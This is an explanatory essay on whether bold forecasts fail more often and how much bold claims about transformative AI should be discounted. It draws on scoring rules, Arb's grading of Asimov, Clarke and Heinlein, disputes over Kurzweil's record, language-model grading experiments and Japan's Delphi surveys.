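# Do bold forecasts fail more often, and how much should bold claims about AI be discounted?

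## What makes a forecast bold, and how is a forecast scored?

People often doubt a prediction because it is extreme, even when they can find no particular flaw in the argument for it. They may doubt a founder who expects a start-up to become the next Google, or a commentator who expects colleges to be obsolete in ten years. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often meet this reaction because some of them describe changes as large as the industrial revolution. The reaction is itself a kind of forecast, and researchers can check it by collecting predictions and comparing them with what happened.

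In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to state the "too wild" reaction more exactly. He suggested that the reaction usually comes from some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, there may be millions of start-ups, and almost none of them become anything like Google, whatever their founders believed. That gives a starting probability, and the founder then needs evidence strong enough to raise it.

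The listener's reasoning is sound up to this point, but it doesn't show that the founder has the odds wrong. A founder who put the chance at one in a thousand would agree with the listener. Whether people who make extreme claims also overrate them is an empirical question that can't be settled with anecdotes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) observed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list the embarrassing ones.

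### Four kinds of boldness

Boldness is how far a forecast goes beyond what people expected when the forecaster made it. For example, an economist might predict in 2026 that a country's economic growth will reach 3% in 2035, after decades of about 2% a year.

| Dimension | What it measures | A bolder version of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The size of the predicted change, compared with the existing trend | Growth will reach 10% in 2035 |
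| Specificity | How many separate details must all hold | Growth will reach 3% in 2035, with unemployment below 4% and manufacturing in the lead |
| Horizon | The time between making the forecast and the date it is about | Growth will reach 3% in 2050 |
| Distance from the consensus | The gap from the average or median view of other informed forecasters at the time | Growth will reach 3% in 2035, when most other economists expect 1% |

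In the last row the economist's words have not changed at all. Only the other economists have moved.

A forecast can be bold on one dimension but not on another. If everyone else expects a boom, an economist who predicts another decade of 2% growth is far from the consensus but predicts no change in the trend. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which is very specific but predicts little more than continued growth. It also includes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That forecast predicts a large change but is vague, because it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. Graders often have to leave out such vague forecasts, so a track record can lack the grand, loose predictions that made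 people suspicious of forecasters.

Horizon needs the most care, because a longer horizon weakens a forecast that something will happen "by" a given date. "Growth will exceed 10% in some year by 2050" is a weaker claim than the same sentence with 2030, since every future in which the 2030 version comes true is also one in which the 2050 version does. Karnofsky's probabilities for AI that could automate most of the work of scientific and technological progress rise in this way, from more than 10% by 2036 to about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. It would be a logical error to think such AI less likely by 2100 than by 2036 because 2100 is further off. For forecasts about a single date ("in 2035", "in 2050"), neither version implies the other, and a longer horizon leaves more time for things to go differently.

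A transformative claim about AI is a claim that it will change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The idea comes from Karnofsky (2016), who defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this definition left a lot to judgement and added more concrete tests. One is whether AI can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

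Many readers still took the phrase to mean something milder. Muehlhauser's 2019 note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, explained that "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy had in mind. Such claims are also hard to grade because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would look like. A claim that AI will be transformative can therefore be extreme in magnitude but quite unspecific.

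### Counting hits

The simplest way to grade a forecaster is the hit rate, the share of graded predictions that turn out correct. A guide by weather scientists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses a made-up year of daily rain forecasts as an example. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and it rains on 82 of them, so those predictions have a hit rate of 68%.

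Whether 68% is good depends on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. It rained on 105 of the 365 days, or 29%, so someone who picked days at random would have been right much less often. The base rate depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to count. Counting only days in the rainy season would give a higher rate than counting the whole year. Muehlhauser points out that without a comparison to a base rate, a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

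(Meteorologists use "hit rate" for something else: the share of rainy days that the forecaster saw coming, here 82 out of 105, or 78%. The other 23 rainy days were misses. Misses matter for bold claims too, since a person who never predicts a large change never has a bold forecast fail, and also misses every large change that comes.)

Hit rates don't account for how sure the forecaster was, but calibration does. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) gives the example of a hockey forecaster, who is well calibrated if the home team wins 40% of the games for which the forecaster gave it a 40% chance.

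Suppose someone makes ten bold claims, gives each a 10% chance, and one comes true. Nine of the ten predictions failed, but the forecaster was perfectly calibrated, because the 10% hit rate matches the stated probability. A reader who took the 10% at face value would have been right to do so. If the forecaster had given each claim a 60% chance, the same hit rate would have meant they were badly overconfident. A low hit rate justifies marking forecasters down only when it falls below the probabilities they gave.

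Whether bold forecasts come true less often than cautious ones is therefore a separate question from whether they come true less often than the forecasters said they would. We should expect bold forecasts to come true less often if forecasters are honest and know that large changes are rare, but that doesn't imply that the forecasters' probabilities were too high. Karnofsky's 2016 essay put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, that alone could not show that 10% was too high, because a 10% chance means it was more likely not to arrive.

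Many forecasts are hard to score because they give no probabilities. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts often do not mention confidence, or use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different people interpret very differently. The hit rates researchers have calculated for futurists can show whether the bolder predictions failed more often. But to show overconfidence, a grader has to decide what probability the futurist had in mind, since "will" rarely means 100%.

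### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is not enough by itself. Home teams won 53% of the games in the 2020–21 season of the National Hockey League, and Guthrie and Franck note that a forecaster who said 53% before every game would be well calibrated and of no help to anyone. What this forecaster lacks is resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. (Guthrie and Franck use "boldness" for the spread of a forecaster's probabilities, which is a separate idea from the boldness of a claim.)

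Suppose that 20 claims out of 100 come true. Ann gives every claim 20%. Ben gives 60% to 20 of the claims, of which 12 come true, and 10% to the other 80, of which 8 come true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben has any resolution.

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a claim 10% scores 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it comes true. Across the 100 claims, Ann scores 0.16 and Ben 0.12, and the difference of 0.04 is Ben's resolution. In general, the score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with.

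The score is named after Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain. They scored 0.095 on today's scale, which halves Brier's original scores. Forecasting 30% every time, which is how often it rained, would have scored 0.21. Comparisons like this are essential for rare events, because someone who gives 0% to each of a hundred events, one of which happens, gets a near-perfect 0.01 without any skill.

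The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If a forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance, the score is 0.11 if the claim fails and 2.30 if it comes true. The log score penalizes confident errors heavily. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses the log score with the sign reversed, and its *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't.

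Here is how the two scores treat four people who judge the same ten claims, one of which comes true.

| Probability given to each claim | Hit rate of the claims | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.130 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.730 | 2.08 |

The hit rate is the same for all four. The person who said 10% does best on both the Brier score and the log score. The person who said 1% does better than the person who said 30% on the Brier score, but worse on the log score, because the one success adds a 4.6-point penalty to the 1% forecast. The choice of score therefore affects how heavily a forecaster is penalised for dismissing a claim that comes true.

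Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Metaculus gives the example of someone who believes an event is 80% likely, using a rescaled log score on which higher is better. Saying 80% earns 28 points on average, saying 90% earns 21, and saying 70% earns 24, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the expected score. Scores are directly comparable only when people forecast the same things. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that otherwise a difference in scores may reflect how predictable the events were.

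### What would justify a discount?

Applying a boldness discount means lowering the probability of a claim because the claim is bold. If an author gives a bold claim a 40% probability and a reader lowers it to 25% for that reason, the discount is 15 percentage points, which cuts the odds in half. Few people object to every discount, so the dispute is about how large it should be. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky accepted that readers should discount AI researchers' forecasts "to some degree", since researchers tend to be enthusiastic about their own field. He also accepted that a development as extreme as transformative AI faces a fairly high burden of argument, but he rejected an extreme discount.

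How much to discount a forecast also depends on whether its author has already allowed for rarity. If the author started from a low base rate and worked up to 40% on the evidence, a reader who cuts the figure because such events are rare counts rarity twice. The reader would have a separate reason to cut it if people who make bold claims habitually overrate their evidence, which can be checked against outcomes.

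The test needs a large set of bold claims with stated probabilities and known outcomes. Suppose forecasters gave 40% to each of 200 bold claims. If 50 come true, a reader who cut 40% to 25% applied the right discount, while cutting it to 35% was too little and cutting it to 5% was far too much. If 80 come true, the forecasters were calibrated and needed no discount, and if 100 do, they were too timid. Statisticians who check medical risk models make the same comparison between average predicted risk and the actual rate of events. They also calculate a calibration slope, which measures the spread of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a slope below 1 suggests the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 suggests they are too moderate. If a reader has already pulled the probabilities towards the average, a slope above 1 suggests that the reader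 pulled them too far.

The test also needs ordinary claims from the same people for comparison. If their ordinary 40% claims also come true only 25% of the time, they are overconfident in general, and a reader should discount all their forecasts equally. Only the extra shortfall among the bold claims supports a discount for boldness.

Very bold claims are the hardest to test, because few should come true even if the forecasters are right about the odds. Ten independent claims that each have a 10% chance will all fail about 35% of the time, and a hundred with a 1% chance will all fail about 37% of the time. A record with no successes in that many claims is therefore weak evidence against the forecasters. It is weaker still if the claims depend on one another. Ten forecasts that all require the same breakthrough in AI will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide little more evidence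 than one forecast would.

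## Do futurists' bolder predictions come true less often?

Futurists write about the long-run future for a general audience, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check. They rarely gave probabilities, so their record is mainly useful for testing whether their bolder predictions failed more often than their tamer ones. That requires rating both how bold each prediction was and whether it came true. Arb Research, a small consultancy, rated the predictions of three science-fiction writers in this way in 2022.

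### How Arb graded the predictions

Karnofsky commissioned the study because the economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Cowen warned against picking people who are famous because they got some big things right. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. They became famous for their stories, and Arb graded only their non-fiction.

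Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three authors' non-fiction. Its researchers used text searches and manual reading to extract every prediction they could find, then dropped those unrelated to technology. With help from contractors, they marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. Arb also offered critics $5 for every entry it changed in response to their criticism.

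Most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so the graders often used deadlines the author hadn't set. Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years, which were nearly all of them. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Asimov had 23 right and 29 wrong (44% right), Clarke 129 and 148 (47%), and Heinlein 19 and 41 (32%).

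Arb marked Asimov right for predicting in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, but wrong for expecting ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke correctly predicted in 1950 that unmanned rockets would make the first surveys of the planets, but wrongly predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel.

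### Did the difficult predictions fail more often?

Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, meaning how far it seemed to depart from what people thought at the time.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Common knowledge at the time |
| 2 | What most experts expected |
| 3 | A guess, but one that continued an existing trend |
| 4 | "Above trend, or oddly detailed" |
| 5 | "Prescient", when there was no trend to extrapolate |

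This scale combines distance from the consensus, magnitude ("above trend") and specificity ("oddly detailed"), but not the fourth kind of boldness, horizon. Karnofsky called a prediction difficult if Arb rated it 4 or 5, and reported how many of those came true. Subtracting those figures from the totals gives the record on the easier predictions.

| Author | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) | Other predictions (1 to 3) | Odds ratio |
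|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 right (48%) | 13 of 31 right (42%) | 1.3 |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 right (58%) | 115 of 253 right (45%) | 1.7 |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 right (6%) | 18 of 43 right (42%) | 0.09 |
| All three | 25 of 62 right (40%) | 146 of 327 right (45%) | 0.84 |

For all three authors together, the difficult predictions had 25 right and 37 wrong, or 0.68 right for each wrong one. The others had 146 right and 181 wrong, or 0.81. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 0.84. A ratio below 1 means the difficult predictions were right less often.

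The pooled difference is small and comes entirely from Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke together got 24 of 45 difficult predictions right (53%) and 128 of 284 others (45%). So accuracy depended much more on who made the prediction than on whether it was difficult.

The three authors also had almost the same hit rate on the easier predictions, between 42% and 45%. Their hit rates diverged only on the difficult ones, so a reader who had checked just the easier predictions would have had no reason to trust Heinlein less than Clarke.

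The subject of a prediction also mattered more than its difficulty. The futurists were right 51% of the time (110 of 216) about what technology would be able to do, but only 35% of the time (61 of 173) about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov got 11 of 15 predictions right about what technology would be able to do and 12 of 37 about its interaction with the economy or culture.

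There are too few predictions here to settle much. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio would run from about 0.5 to 1.5. The data are therefore consistent with difficulty halving the odds of being right or raising them by half. Asimov's and Clarke's ratios are both compatible with no effect.

Heinlein's failure on difficult predictions is harder to attribute to luck. If difficulty had made no difference, the chance of his getting at most one of the 17 right would have been about 1 in 180. But Karnofsky noted that many of Heinlein's predictions were outlandish claims about space travel. Such claims tend to fail together, so the 16 misses may amount to only a few independent ones. If the graders had judged one more difficult prediction correct, Heinlein's ratio would also have more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19.

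The ratings are a bigger worry, because the raters knew what had happened. The label for a 5 is "prescient", a word people normally use for predictions that came true. Raters who used it that way would give successes a 5 and failures a lower rating, making difficult predictions look more accurate than they were. Hindsight can also make difficult predictions look less accurate. A phone that displays documents seems obvious to anyone who owns one, so a rater may mark a good prediction of it as easy.

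Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult, then lowered its difficulty rating to 3. Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

The verdicts were also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", to be paid for on delivery. Arb took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong, but one reader argued that Heinlein meant only that the technology would exist if somebody paid for it. Counting all the ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong lowers every hit rate but barely changes the comparison between the difficult predictions (34%) and the others (38%).

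Karnofsky's choice of authors avoids the selection that Cowen warned about, but other selection effects may remain. Writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may be less likely to be counted among the Big Three. Asimov also wrote a great deal of popular science, so his record may be better than most novelists' would be.

### Why do estimates of Kurzweil's record differ so much?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made bolder predictions than most futurists, and gave them dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts in detail what life would be like in 2009 and 2019, based on the theory that technology improves exponentially.

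For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers, nine of whom graded Kurzweil's 172 predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave 30% and 57%. The two groups' hit rates for the same book differ by 12 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between difficult and easier predictions in Arb's data.

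The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated in 2020. According to Karnofsky's summary, 52% were flatly false, and "false or weakly false" outnumbered "true or weakly true" by almost three to one.

Nobody rated how bold Kurzweil's statements were, but the ones with the best and worst ratings suggest that his bolder predictions failed more often. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and judged them all false. One was that a fully convincing sense of touch would be widely available. The two statements with the best ratings were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would still be a political concern despite strong encryption. Armstrong argued that neither was a safe bet in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes. Still, both predicted that existing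 problems would persist, while the five false statements predicted large changes in how people live. In that respect, Kurzweil's record looks more like Heinlein's than Asimov's.

Kurzweil's own, very different assessment counted 127 of 147 predictions about 2009 as correct (86%), of which 115 were right and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* covers another self-assessment, which rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, still uses the 86% figure, as in Diamandis (2026), *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

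Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, judged only four of 59 Kurzweil predictions correct, or 7%. Kurzweil had graded a different list, of 147 predictions about 2009. Luu used a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had once cited in support of the 86% figure. Most of its entries are about 2019, and Kurzweil's predictions for that year were less accurate.

They also had different ideas of what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil scores 50% if these count as two predictions and 0% if they count as one. Splitting a text finely adds many easy hits like the one about local roads, but it can also multiply failures when several statements depend on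 one technology that never arrived.

Strict and generous readers will also interpret a prediction's wording differently. Kurzweil predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. One commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a technology "common" once it was on sale, while most people would wait until seeing one was no longer surprising.

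Luu's strictness can mislead too. In the 2019 grading, "true" made up 12% of all the volunteers' ratings. Luu objected to pooling the ratings because not everyone rated every statement, and instead averaged the scores for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", so Luu put the real figure nearer 3%. But averaging on a five-point scale pulls scores towards the middle. If 27 volunteers call a statement true and 7 call it false, its average rounds to "weakly true". The same method cuts the share of flatly false statements from 52% to 30%, which favours Kurzweil, though Luu did not stress this. Armstrong had also found that excluding volunteers who skipped statements made no real difference to the 2019 results.

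The volunteers rated roughly 30–42% of the 2009 predictions and about a quarter of the 2019 ones "true or weakly true." These figures are better evidence than either the 86% or the 7% estimate.

### What did the better predictors do differently?

Luu wanted to know which ways of predicting work, and started from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid picking favourites. Those who made enough clear predictions to score did badly. Patrick Dixon, who wrote *Futurewise* (1998), scored 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of *Visions* (1997). Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), were mostly too vague to score.

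For contrast, Luu then looked at people remembered for good predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about 4.5 of them right. Internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s had no dates to check. But Luu thought their general picture very accurate, including the idea that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. (Luu also included the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won 23 of 23 bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against other people's bold claims.)

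Luu argued that the good predictors knew their subjects in depth, while most of the futurists had picked up only the buzzwords. The good predictors also studied their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought Luu's grading was too generous. Most of the futurists publicized their hits and kept using the same method.

Luu writes that the futurists also applied one or two big ideas to everything. Some thought computers would solve any problem, including social ones. The most popular idea was that exponential growth would continue or speed up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and he expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within ten years. Luu found that the actual gain had been about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

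A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a long-range forecast. Something that doubles every 18 months grows about 10,000-fold in 20 years, but if it doubles every 24 months it grows only about 1,000-fold. A futurist who overestimates the rate makes a forecast that is both bolder and less accurate. This is one reason to expect larger errors in bolder forecasts when they extend a curve.

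Forecasters can get a trend right and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005. Pessimists made similar mistakes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

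Luu's explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu acknowledged that choosing the successful predictors from memory may have favoured people who were lucky. Yegge, one of those predictors, also predicted moderate changes over a few years, while the futurists predicted transformed societies over decades, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from caution. The Microsoft memos were ambitious, which makes them the best evidence that bold predictions can succeed when the author knows the field, but Luu judged their general picture rather than each prediction.

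Luu also objected to giving futurists credit for boldness. Suppose one person makes 40 safe predictions and gets 7 right, and a second makes the same 40 and adds 22 wild ones that all fail. People sometimes excuse the second person's lower hit rate because the extra predictions were ambitious, even though they added no hits. Luu thought Kurzweil's record was like this, because his hits included such things as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

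Heinlein's record fits that description, since 18 of his 19 hits were among the easier predictions, but Asimov's and Clarke's records do not. Boldness deserves credit only when bold predictions come true, and an author's overall hit rate can't show whether they did.

### Is this record "fine"?

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report*, concluded for Arb that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thought Asimov's record looked impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and judged the three together "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He admitted that no numerical benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

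Luu accused Karnofsky of overstating the three writers' accuracy. Karnofsky did leave near misses out of the hit rate, although they should count as misses. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers the writers' overall hit rate from 44% to 37%, which is still far above the rates of the futurists on Luu's list.

The more serious objection is that Arb counted some very vague statements as correct. Luu found one marked "unambiguously right" that predicted only that something "may well" happen, which is true whether or not it happens. Arb's researchers acknowledged that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none named a year, a technology and a level of performance. Some of the gap between 44% and 7% therefore exists because vague predictions are easy to count as correct. Vagueness undermines the comparison between difficult and easier predictions only if one group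 was vaguer than the other, and nobody has measured that.

Karnofsky repeatedly saw hit rates of 40–50% for interesting predictions, for example in a list that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose makers forecast the following year and later grade themselves, has a similar record, with 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Counting each partial hit as half a hit raises the rate to 57%, and excluding partial hits, as Karnofsky did with Arb's near misses, raises it to 59%.

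The similarity may reflect which predictions people choose to publish more than how skilled they are. Few readers want a list of certainties, and few authors publish a list they expect to fail, so authors tend to choose statements that are neither obvious nor absurd and end up with a middling hit rate. This selection would also help explain why Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did no worse than their easier ones, because an author may publish an unusual claim only after finding good reasons for it.

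Nobody has a good base rate for any of these lists. Armstrong argued that even a 30% success rate is much better than chance for Kurzweil, because the predictions were specific and most random statements about the future would be false. But when asked how to calculate the chance rate, Armstrong said there was no decent way to do it. One reader suggested asking non-experts to mark in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agreed with, then checking who did better. Another pointed out that much of the work is thinking of the prediction.

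Karnofsky accepts the criticism that past futurists were overconfident but rejects the claim that they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Karnofsky uses this distinction to defend forecasts about AI.

The distinction is sound, but the Big Three's predictions can test only the second criticism, because Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were. If we read every "will" in their non-fiction as 90% confidence, they were badly overconfident throughout, since their easier predictions came true 45% of the time and their difficult ones 40%. Difficulty adds about 4 percentage points to the shortfall, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. These data therefore support discounting confident prose heavily and boldness slightly, if at all.

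### Can language models do the grading?

Studying a few dozen more authors would help show whether Heinlein or Clarke is typical, but Arb's study took about eight person-weeks. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage tried to automate parts of it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he describes giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded.

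Arb found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15. Ten matched, and the model gave seven of these the same score as Arb did. It missed four of Arb's predictions, perhaps because it excluded two as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar claims about space. On different runs over the same text, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions, while o1 found between 12 and 17.

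Seven out of ten is encouraging, but one article is too small a sample to show much about accuracy. Spicer also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, after finding that it graded more harshly. A test of boldness needs difficulty ratings, which the models didn't attempt and Spicer expected to be harder to automate.

A later exercise, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, used models to help extract predictions from a 2021 scenario about AI. A model sometimes merged several predictions into one, such as those about a system's size, training time and cost. But it also caught a prediction that the human reader had skipped, even though its sentence contained the word "predict".

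In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a much larger grading, described in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025). He took the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. For each of the 930 discussions, GPT-5.1 summarized what had happened since, picked the most prescient and most wrong comments, and gave individual commenters letter grades. The run took about an hour and cost about $58.

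Cost is therefore no longer the obstacle, but the grades don't yet show whether bolder predictions fail more often. Karpathy did not publish a comparison with human graders. A letter grade also mixes accuracy with insight, and he didn't ask the model to rate how surprising each comment was in 2015. Adding that rating now would not be enough, because a model whose training data includes the outcomes is as exposed to hindsight bias as Arb's raters were. Its ratings of difficulty would be more convincing if they were based only on text written before the outcome.

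## How well have expert panels predicted new technology?

A futurist's record depends heavily on one person's judgement. Surveys of many experts avoid that problem, and some contain hundreds of old technology predictions. The longest series is from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 about the next 30 years of science and technology. Experts have since graded the older surveys.

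### The Delphi method

The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method, which was developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The organisers send a group of experts a questionnaire, then send them the same questions again with a summary of the group's answers and invite them to reconsider. Some experts move towards the majority, so the answers tend to converge. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, says one attraction of the method in Japan is that nobody has to contradict a colleague in person.

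Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) describes its ninth survey in *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010). Twelve committees with 135 members wrote 832 "topics", short descriptions of things that might happen, such as a drug that stops cancer from spreading. NISTEP sent out 3,992 questionnaires, mostly to people the committees had nominated, and 2,900 came back from the second round. For each topic they knew something about, respondents chose a period in which it would happen, from 2011–2015 to after 2040, or answered "never" or "don't know". NISTEP used the median date as the group's forecast and the first and third quartiles to show how much respondents disagreed.

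Feedback in the second round makes experts agree somewhat more and makes some of their forecasts slightly more cautious. Yokoo and Koshiba analyzed the tenth survey and found that the second round changed the median date for about 20% of topics, usually making it two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half the topics.

### What does a 70% success rate mean?

In 2010 the ninth survey's committees also graded each topic from the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that they graded about 70% of topics as fully or partially realised. Cuhls gives similar figures of 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys, respectively.

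The five surveys contained 4,320 topics, or 360 per committee on average. NISTEP scheduled each committee to do its grading in one meeting, where it also had to discuss the first results of the new survey.

In a later and more thorough check, the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, graded 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys for NISTEP. Its staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked NISTEP's network of experts about unclear cases, and had specialists review the results. In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the institute again put the share of fully or partially realised topics at about 70%, even though the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier graders had marked as not realised.

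This looks much better than the futurists' record, but the 2010 graders did not check whether forecasts came true on time because, as Yokoo explains, it can be hard to say in which year a technology arrived. A topic from 1971 that experts expected in 1980 could count as a success even if it came true in 2009.

For the same reason, the 70% can't show whether the experts were overconfident. Half the respondents who gave a date expected the topic by the median date, so one could read that date as a forecast that the topic had about an even chance of happening by then. If the experts were calibrated, about half the topics should then have come true by their median dates. This reading is rough, because disagreement between experts is not the same as one expert's uncertainty. Testing the experts' calibration this way requires the years in which the topics actually came true.

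The 70% also depends on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the status of each survey's topics about 20 years later, including how many were partial successes. The last column below counts each partial success as half.

| Survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Half credit for partial |
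|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

With half credit, the experts' success rates are between 39% and 53%, about the same as those of the better futurists.

The committees could also be generous with partial credit, giving it when some of a topic's content had happened or when the topic had come true from some points of view but not others. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, all of them only partially. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which respondents had expected in 2017 and the committees marked as partially realised by the end of 2009. Another was that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget.

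### Did the longer-range topics do worse?

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% in the first survey to 10% in the fifth. The fall may partly reflect a change in the surveys rather than worse forecasting. The Institute for Future Engineering found that topics the experts expected soon made up 24% of the first survey and only 1.7% of the fifth, so fewer of the fifth survey's topics were due within 20 years.

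The later surveys also contained more topics about a technology coming into widespread use. These topics depend on social conditions and are hard to grade, so graders often marked them as partially realised.

These changes can't explain the whole decline. The second survey had a larger share of short-term topics than the first (32%), yet fewer of its topics were fully realised (21%). The share with no success also fell from 36% to 16% between these two surveys, a very large change for two similar exercises. They were graded five years apart, so stricter or looser standards may explain part of the difference.

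Yokoo found that topics the experts expected early were more likely to come true. The committees graded every topic at the same time, so the early ones had longer to come true after their expected dates. In the 2010 grading, a 1971 topic expected in 1980 had 30 extra years, while one expected in 2000 had only ten. The early topics would probably have looked better even if the experts had misjudged every date by the same amount, so the finding is weak evidence that longer-horizon forecasts are less accurate.

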